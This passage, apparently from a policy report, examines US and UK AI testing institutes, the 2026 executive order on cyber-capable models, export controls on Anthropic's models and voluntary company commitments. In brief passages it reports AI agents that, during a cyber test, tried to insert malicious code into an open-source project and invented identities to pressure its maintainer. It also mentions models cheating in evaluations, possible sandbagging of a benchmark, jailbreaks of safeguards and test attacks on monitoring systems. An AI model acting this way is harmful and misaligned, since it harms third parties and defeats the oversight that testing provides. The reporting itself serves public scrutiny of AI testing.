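The mission changed more than the rhetoric suggests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the current duties and directs the staff towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's reporting duty had also covered whether a model could replicate itself or influence events, and neither subject is on the list. The words "such as" allow the staff to study both, but a director could leave them out without departing from the mission.

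CAISI also has tasks related to international competition. It compares American models with those of adversaries and looks for back doors, or hidden ways into a system, in foreign models. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This could discourage CAISI from being frank about American models, because if it published evidence of a serious danger in one, a foreign regulator could cite that evidence to support the kind of rule CAISI is meant to oppose.

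Carvao (2025), in an opinion article written a month after the renaming, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more hopeful, describing the institute's "core mission" as continuing under a new name with support from both parties. Both wrote too early to have much evidence. Events over the following year supported MacKenzie's view on the capacity to test, but made Carvao's concern about accountability look more justified.

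CAISI's later work also went beyond its mission list. For example, it has written about models that cheat in evaluations. Cheating may make a model appear to have skills it lacks, or hide a fault. NIST has also published practices for preparing for incidents while a model is still being trained or tested.

The second renaming had less to do with testing. It followed Trump's directive to agencies on the term "super intelligence", which The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) dates to 29 September 2026. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in the list of duties, but some older NIST publications still carry the name CAISI.

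### Access to models

The testing agreements outlasted the first renaming and later grew in number. OpenAI let the American and British institutes study ChatGPT's cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and later let them red-team its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI, as reported by CyberScoop, the work with NIST led to insights about two new kinds of vulnerability. This gives the company a commercial reason to continue, because government testers may find such flaws before criminals do.

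On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release and do related research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan. The number of companies with agreements rose from two to five, not including Meta, even though Trump had ended the compulsory reporting of test results.

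The new administration could renegotiate the agreements to suit its own priorities, so it had less reason to abandon them. But the government under Trump might no longer want the broad safety research that a company had agreed to under Biden, and the company might not accept new terms.

Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This is good evidence that CAISI remained active but weaker evidence that its testing was thorough, because an evaluation can be anything from a short check of one ability to weeks of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.

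The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week. Visitors first saw an error message and were later redirected to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. But two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was still testing frontier models.

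It is harder to tell what companies do with CAISI's findings. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, they published documents describing the models' tests and risks. Transformer found that these documents credited the British institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, or companies may have fixed the faults without naming the source, but the documents give no sign that American government testing made any difference.

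### Leaders, staff and money

CAISI's leadership has been its least stable part. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

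CAISI kept some of its experts through these changes, including Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. He was still CAISI's head of AI safety in mid-2026, a year after "safety" was removed from the institute's name. Transformer described the staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, which suggests that CAISI kept its capacity to test despite losing directors. But skilled testers may struggle to get officials to listen to them if they have no settled leader.

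CAISI seems to have tested Mythos and Fable only days before the Commerce Department restricted their export in 2026, and Fall briefed officials on what the technology could do. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

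Control over CAISI has also been moving towards the White House. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

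ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, quoted two former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought CAISI might gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working closer to the president.

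The move's defenders have a point about influence, since CAISI had little inside NIST, but the move is a risk to durability. White House advisers normally leave with the president they serve, while NIST is a permanent laboratory whose staff work for one administration after another. If decisions about testing depend on Kratsios and Cairncross, the next president will inherit an office used to taking direction from people who have left.

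CAISI's funding is small compared with the industry it tests. ABC News gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 total at about $15 million and the British budget at almost six times that. Both accounts imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The $5 million gap between the American figures comes from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. About a third of CAISI's 2026 funding was therefore temporary.

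CAISI has defenders outside the administration, as Foster's theory of policy feedback would predict for a body useful to organised groups. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, no statute sets out CAISI's duties, and the commerce secretary can change them, as Lutnick did in 2025.

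### What the public can still read

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put Trump's new testing order, EO 14409, into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, and *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) summarised the Journal's report. Officials were worried that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

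Testers can have good reason to keep some results secret. If they find that a particular sequence of requests makes a model explain how to attack a power grid, publishing the sequence would help attackers until the developer fixed the fault. But testers can often publish the conclusion without the method. They could state, for example, that a model found and exploited flaws in a simulated company network, without describing the flaws. A pause on all reports withholds the conclusions as well as the methods.

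Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again as far as possible. In his letter, he accepted that the National Security Agency had an important role, but argued that open findings help American researchers and companies and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd belongs to the president's party and defended the reports as a way to compete with China, so the demand for openness did not come only from people who wanted stricter regulation.

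NIST has published some of CAISI's research since the June instruction, so ABC News's report in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is too sweeping. NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. In July, it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the British institute of a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. NIST has also invited comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

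Both of those evaluations covered Chinese models that their developers had released for anyone to download, or planned to. CAISI didn't need a confidential agreement to test such models, and it didn't risk any partner's goodwill by publishing the results. The two institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber abilities, according to UK AISI. An administration keen to show American leadership had little reason to suppress that finding.

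The pause therefore seems to have done most harm to public knowledge of American models, which CAISI can test before release and other researchers usually can't. A developer may still learn about the problems CAISI found and fix them, but customers, journalists and members of Congress can't check whether the government had concerns about a model when it went on sale. Publications like the 2024 joint evaluation of o1 would let them check.

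### Britain's institute under two governments

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the American one. It did so without an act of Parliament, so a later government could have closed it by ministerial decision. Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on freedom of speech.

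The change of government in Britain was easier for a testing institute to survive than the one in America. Labour had campaigned for stricter AI rules than the Conservatives had, so a body that studied the dangers of AI suited its plans, whereas Trump had campaigned against Biden's approach. The British case is therefore better evidence of how well an institute can do when successive governments support it than of how it would fare under a hostile one.

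The institute continued to research safety in the older sense after its name changed. In March 2025, a month after the change, it set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a later paper by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and found no confirmed sabotage.

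One of the four was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the testers received before its release. The institute has also run test attacks on the systems that frontier companies use internally to monitor their own models, and it described early lessons from this work in July 2026. The companies allowed the attacks even though the institute had no legal power over them.

The institute's earlier findings give companies a reason to cooperate. During 2025 it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons, and found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to UK AISI. Some were universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's refusals across a wide range of requests. The institute also released testing software, including Inspect, that other governments, companies and academics now use. They could keep using it if the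 institute closed, so the software comes close to what Lowande and Poznansky call an immutable result.

UK AISI has continued to publish, even when the news was embarrassing. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test that should have been routine. The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute published further research on testing on 28 September and 23 November.

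| In 2026 | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly funds | $10 million to $15 million | About $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Early access to models | By voluntary agreement, with five companies in May | By companies' consent |
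| Reports on models | Paused in June, with later reports on Chinese models | Continuing |
| Power to compel a test | None | None |

Money explains part of the gap in results, since a larger staff can test more models for longer. Political connections may explain some of the rest. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These links help its findings reach people who can act on them, but the links depend on individuals, and a new prime minister could choose another adviser.

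In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised to go further, with binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. But two years after the election, Transformer described the institute as still lacking direct regulatory powers. If OpenAI or Anthropic refused to provide its next model, the institute could complain publicly or wait for the release, but it could not order the company to cooperate. Both companies are American, so even a British statute would have been easier to enforce over sales in Britain than over access to unreleased models in California.

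South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, and the act took effect in January 2026 under his successor, Lee Jae-myung. It gives the science ministry a legal basis for running an AI safety institute. Lee can't remove that basis without the Assembly, though he could ignore the institute's advice. The change of government has not tested the law's durability much, because Lee's party held the majority in the Assembly that passed it.

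### Whether dropping "safety" helped

The British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in the first half of 2025, and both institutes continued testing. In Britain, Labour had kept the institute for seven months before renaming it, which is evidence against the idea that a testing body survives a change of government by dropping "safety" and turning to security.

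The idea is more convincing in the United States. Trump's officials associated AI safety with Biden and with regulation, and a new name let them keep a useful team without appearing to keep his policy. The security mission also gave Republicans such as Budd something to defend. But the name they chose in 2025 replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation", and the new focus on security appeared in the institute's list of duties. That focus required little new work. OpenAI's cooperation with the institute already covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, so officials could keep many of the same tests and describe them differently.

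Becoming CAISI did not protect the institute from interference. After the change, Burns lost his job, the department removed its announcement of the May agreements, and officials halted the model reports. The testing itself probably survived because it was useful. By 2026 the administration was worried about models that could find and exploit software flaws, and CAISI had people who could measure that ability and companies willing to give them access.

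Security work can also make an institute easier to bypass. Once officials treat test results as national security information, they have a reason to withhold them and to prefer agencies that handle secrets. Trump's EO 14409 gave the classified tests of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, while CAISI's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations. But security work doesn't have to be secret. Britain's institute also works on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and its director came from an intelligence agency, yet it still publishes what it finds about American models.

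## The 2026 order and what "voluntary" testing means

Trump signed EO 14409 on 2 June 2026, more than sixteen months after revoking Biden's order on AI. Much of the new order is about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against cyberattack. In section 3, which covers the testing of AI models, Trump told officials to set up a secret test and a process that developers could join voluntarily.

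### How the process works

The secret test is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks used to score different models. Trump assigned it to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and told them to set the threshold of "advanced cyber capabilities" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. According to the Federal Register text, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the threshold. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, an analysis of how federal purchasing might change the scheme, Tillipman (2026) takes it to cover the designation of each model as well.

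A developer that joins the voluntary framework can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
2. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It can help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

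The government's access can begin 30 days before a developer gives a model to organisations such as banks and power companies, which may happen well before the public release. News reports often say only that the access comes before a public release, which is true but omits the earlier deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes the order as asking for previews of models "before they are released to the public". If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September. If the 30 days ran up to the public release instead, officials would first see the model on 1 November, a month after the banks did. Trump set no minimum gap between the two releases, so a developer could also make both on the same day.

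The clause against compulsory licensing at the end of section 3 of Trump's order limits only what officials can claim under that section. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under statutes.

The new order differs from Biden's in more than its voluntary character:

| | EO 14110 (2023) | EO 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model within scope | Mainly the computing power used in training | A result on a classified test of cyber ability |
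| Who can tell whether a model is covered | The developer, from a published number | The government, after an assessment |
| What the developer does | Must report its plans, security and test results | May give the government access to the model |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, influence over events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| When the government learns of a model | From the planning stage | While the model is under development, if the developer chooses |
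| Power over developers | The DPA | None |

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the benchmark a "sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's order. This is right for cyber risk, because a benchmark directly measures the ability that worries officials. But testers can't score a model that doesn't exist yet, so officials lose the early warning that Biden's reports on training plans gave them. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would also fall outside the process.

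### How Trump came to sign a testing order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company first gave it only to selected users (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, traces the June order to that announcement. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies for ten weeks while they developed the government's response.

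The White House had invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, but it called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to Tillipman, the reported cause was a series of phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders. In public, critics mostly argued that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. They also feared that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system.

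Twelve days later Trump signed a version that gave the government access for up to 30 days instead of 90. It kept the clause on licensing. The shorter period made taking part much less of a burden for companies that replace their best models every few months. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right".

A legal summary on Mondaq called the order "a notable departure" for an administration that had cancelled Biden's order on its first day. Trump now wanted more information from developers, but he still refused to make them share it under his order.

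### Ten days after the signing

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, as Kahn (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

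The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote in his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that "a license is no longer required" to export either model.

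For 18 days, the government required a licence for a frontier model. The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction of Trump's order. It did contradict the order's spirit, but probably not its text, because the Commerce Department used export-control powers and the disclaimer covers only section 3. So a developer can face a compulsory restriction on a model even if Trump's officials keep every promise in that section.

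OpenAI faced milder restrictions. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan "at the request of the US government". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded on the day of OpenAI's limited launch that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary licensing system. Its main objection was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The foundation leans right and the Center for American Progress leans left, so this criticism doesn't follow party lines. The two companies partly agreed with it. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that both wanted a written process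 instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

"Licensing" describes Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because the Commerce Department gave Anthropic an order, while OpenAI agreed to a request. Nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government disable a competitor's two newest products.

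### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through it with the leading developers at the White House on 4 August, and that the companies there agreed to it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Microsoft among the participants. The White House didn't publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks.

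Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, only a limited number of employees may use the model, in a secure environment that logs who has access. Several officials take part in the review instead of a single agency. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

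Excluding open models narrows the order considerably. Trump asked for a threshold based on cyber ability and made no exception for models that anyone can download. Testing before release is especially useful for those models, because a developer can't withdraw one after people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. The exclusion protects small developers and researchers who depend on open models, and the framework reportedly says it doesn't restrict open models after release. But the exclusion also lets a company avoid the review by releasing its model's weights.

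The preference for nearly finished models means testers learn more about the product customers will use, since safeguards and abilities can change late in development. But if they find a serious flaw a few weeks before launch, the developer has less time to fix it and would lose more money by delaying.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. A week earlier, the nonprofit group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies to obtain it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but these revealed the policy only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*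 reported that the government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group. The framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026) reviewed the scheme in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October, two weeks after Trump and six companies had signed their separate accord. Outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

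### What a refusal would cost

Trump attached no penalty to staying out of the framework, so the order doesn't compel anyone to join. But taking part is voluntary in practice only if a company can refuse without losing much. A company that refuses might lose government sales, or officials might use some other power against it. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost a developer $20 million, and the developer has $200 million of federal business. It gains by taking part if it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that refusing would lose that business.

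A developer with no federal business has the most freedom to refuse testing. Rules on government purchasing don't apply directly to its commercial sales, and the framework probably doesn't cover its models if they are open or well behind the leaders. If it declined, it would lose little more than a say in who gets its model early. The model might still be designated, because the order doesn't require the NSA director to wait for a developer's request, and the agency could test the model once it was on sale.

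Federal requirements can still reach such a company through its customers. For example, it might supply a model to a software firm that sells to the Department of Energy. In 2026 the department introduced a contract clause on "unbiased" AI that binds subcontractors at every level. If the department wrote a similar clause on security testing, the software firm would have to require the developer to cooperate or find another model.

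Export controls are a more direct threat, because the Commerce Department can use them against a company that has never sold anything to the government. The developer of a closed frontier model is likely to have foreign users and foreign staff. Refusing testing could therefore be very damaging for a company if its models worry officials, but carries little risk otherwise.

A company that depends on federal contracts has more to lose. Tillipman describes how agencies could make participation a condition of sale without any licensing law, and they might start by treating it as an advantage. For example, two developers might bid to supply a chatbot to a federal agency, with similar prices and quality. The agency can't assess either model's hacking ability itself, so it gives a better security score to the developer that has been through the government's process. The other developer loses the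 contract, even though it has broken no rule. Once most bidders take part, the agency can make participation a minimum requirement.

Tillipman's forecast has good precedents. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program began as guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services, then became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Trump's NSPM-11 also directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct that conflicts with its AI policies. But Tillipman doesn't cite a contract that already requires companies to take part in the testing framework, and suppliers can resist, as they did when they narrowed and delayed the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors.

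Meta's experience suggests that a company could hesitate without immediate punishment. It had no testing agreement when CAISI announced its new partners in May. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that on 24 June the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit its models. By August Meta was among the companies with access to the framework. There is no sign that the government penalised it for the delay, but the delay came during the weeks when Anthropic's models were under export controls, which gave every developer a reason to cooperate.

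Cooperating with testers did not protect Anthropic either. Government testers had spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, so the controls can't have been a punishment for refusing tests. Bove cites a Politico report, however, that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had opposed requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After the controls were lifted, the company went beyond what Trump's order asks for by promising the government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for official research.

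These pressures could outlast EO 14409. If a later president revoked it, the framework might end, but the government would still be a large customer and the Commerce Department would still have its export powers. A company would have to consider both when deciding whether to share a model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest evidence of what can happen to a company that refuses the government comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how Claude models could be used, which began before the testing order. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic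 gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two because it considered Claude unsafe for both purposes.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the DPA to compel it to provide its services if it did not. The "supply chain risk" label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert a security system. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

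Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March and won a temporary block on 26 March, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*. Because the Pentagon had used two statutes, the company also had to bring a separate case in Washington. The courts reached different results:

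| Court | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | 27 August 2026 | Struck down the first designation and the wider bans as unlawful |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | 25 September 2026 | Upheld the second designation, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, and officials had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the bans. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

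The Washington judges considered a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge. Axios had expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

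If both rulings stand, a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose its military business, including work through contractors, but the government can't use that refusal and the company's public criticism to cut it off from everyone else. The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the second ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk. Refusing to let the NSA test a model might count as such a risk more easily than a dispute over surveillance did, because officials could argue that they can't trust software they haven't examined.

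Anthropic had court protection from some of the measures within a month, but by then other developers had seen what could happen to a supplier that said no. Anthropic was unusually well placed to resist. It could pay for two lawsuits, and its models were so useful that the government was discussing work on Mythos while fighting the company in court. A smaller supplier with an ordinary product would have less reason to expect officials to come back.

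### A secret standard and who applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy proposal published in October 2026, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to find it. A faulty task might give a high score to a model that had only memorised a published attack. The developer might then face a month's delay for a model that was no more dangerous than its rivals. The order gives the developer no right to see the assessment or to appeal.

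This slightly overstates the director's independence, because three departments share the work on the benchmark and the director has to consult several other officials. But they all serve the same president, so consultation is a weak substitute for an outside check.

There are strong reasons to keep the test itself secret. A published set of attack tasks would help criminals, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it to stay below the threshold. When tasks become too easy, a small group of officials can also replace them faster than an agency could change a rule.

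These reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. Officials could publish what kinds of ability the benchmark covers, how a developer can dispute a result and who qualifies as a trusted partner, just as students can know the syllabus and pass mark of an exam without seeing the questions. Trump classified the benchmarking process in his order but did not require secrecy for the voluntary framework. Tillipman accepts confidential tests on similar grounds but objects to keeping the standard and the designation confidential too. She would have CAISI publish a common method and let approved outside assessors apply it, with the NSA supplying the classified details.

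Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that only big companies have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up about to train its first frontier model can't plan for a review whose terms it doesn't know. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics supports the voluntary design, but in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warned that classified benchmarks could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

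The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that a power company, for example, could find out whether it was eligible for early access.

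The second change would take little effort and reveal nothing useful to an attacker. It would also make favouritism easier to spot. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly lets one party's national committee, but not the other's, use a new model before an election.

Outside assessors would be more useful for catching technical errors than for resisting political pressure. The proposed centres are independent of developers, but they rely on government sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Outside assessment would also take up part of a 30-day review. The Pentagon could appoint the assessors under existing contracts without waiting for Congress, but a later defence secretary could dismiss them just as easily.

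## Company promises to the White House under two presidents

Biden and Trump both asked AI companies for public promises about safety, Biden in July 2023 and Trump in September 2026. Neither needed a statute, an executive order or a classified benchmark to do so. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no law requires companies to make or keep them.

### What a promise consists of

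The value of a promise depends on who makes it, who receives it, what counts as breaking it, who checks, and what happens if it is broken. In a bank loan, all of these are clear. The borrower and the bank both sign, a missed payment is a breach, the bank can see its own accounts, and a court can order the borrower to pay. When a company promises the president to "advance AI safety research", only the first two are clear. The promise includes no check or penalty, and it is too vague for anyone to say when the company has broken it.

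A company's promise to a government does not lapse when that government leaves office. Trump could cancel Biden's order on AI because it instructed officials to act, but the companies' 2023 commitments gave officials no instructions that he could cancel. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that cancelling the order did not undo the commitments.

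In 2023 the White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The officials who could have done this left in January 2025, and their successors had little reason to press companies on commitments that Biden had negotiated. No later president can revoke a voluntary commitment, but whether a company keeps it depends on whether the company still has its own reasons to, such as its reputation, the demands of customers and staff, or the fear that Congress will legislate if it doesn't.

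### The 2023 commitments

The White House set out eight commitments in a three-page document. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The promise most relevant to testing was to have both company staff and outsiders red-team the models. The tests were to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber abilities, autonomous control of systems, risks to society and wider dangers to national security. Companies also promised to share information with governments and each other about dangerous or unexpected abilities and about attempts to get around safeguards.

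The other six commitments were to protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-made audio and images, publish reports on what models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies made these promises three months before EO 14110 created its reporting duty, and the promises remained in place after Trump ended that duty.

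In July 2023 the commitments covered only models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the best one the company had produced. A smaller developer's new model that improved on its previous best but still trailed GPT-4 would therefore have been covered only by the September wording. Because both versions considered only overall power, a company could leave out a specialised biology model that was weak at most tasks but very good at a dangerous one.

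The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so by their own terms the commitments still apply in December 2026. It is less clear whether a state or foreign law would release a company from them.

### How well companies kept them

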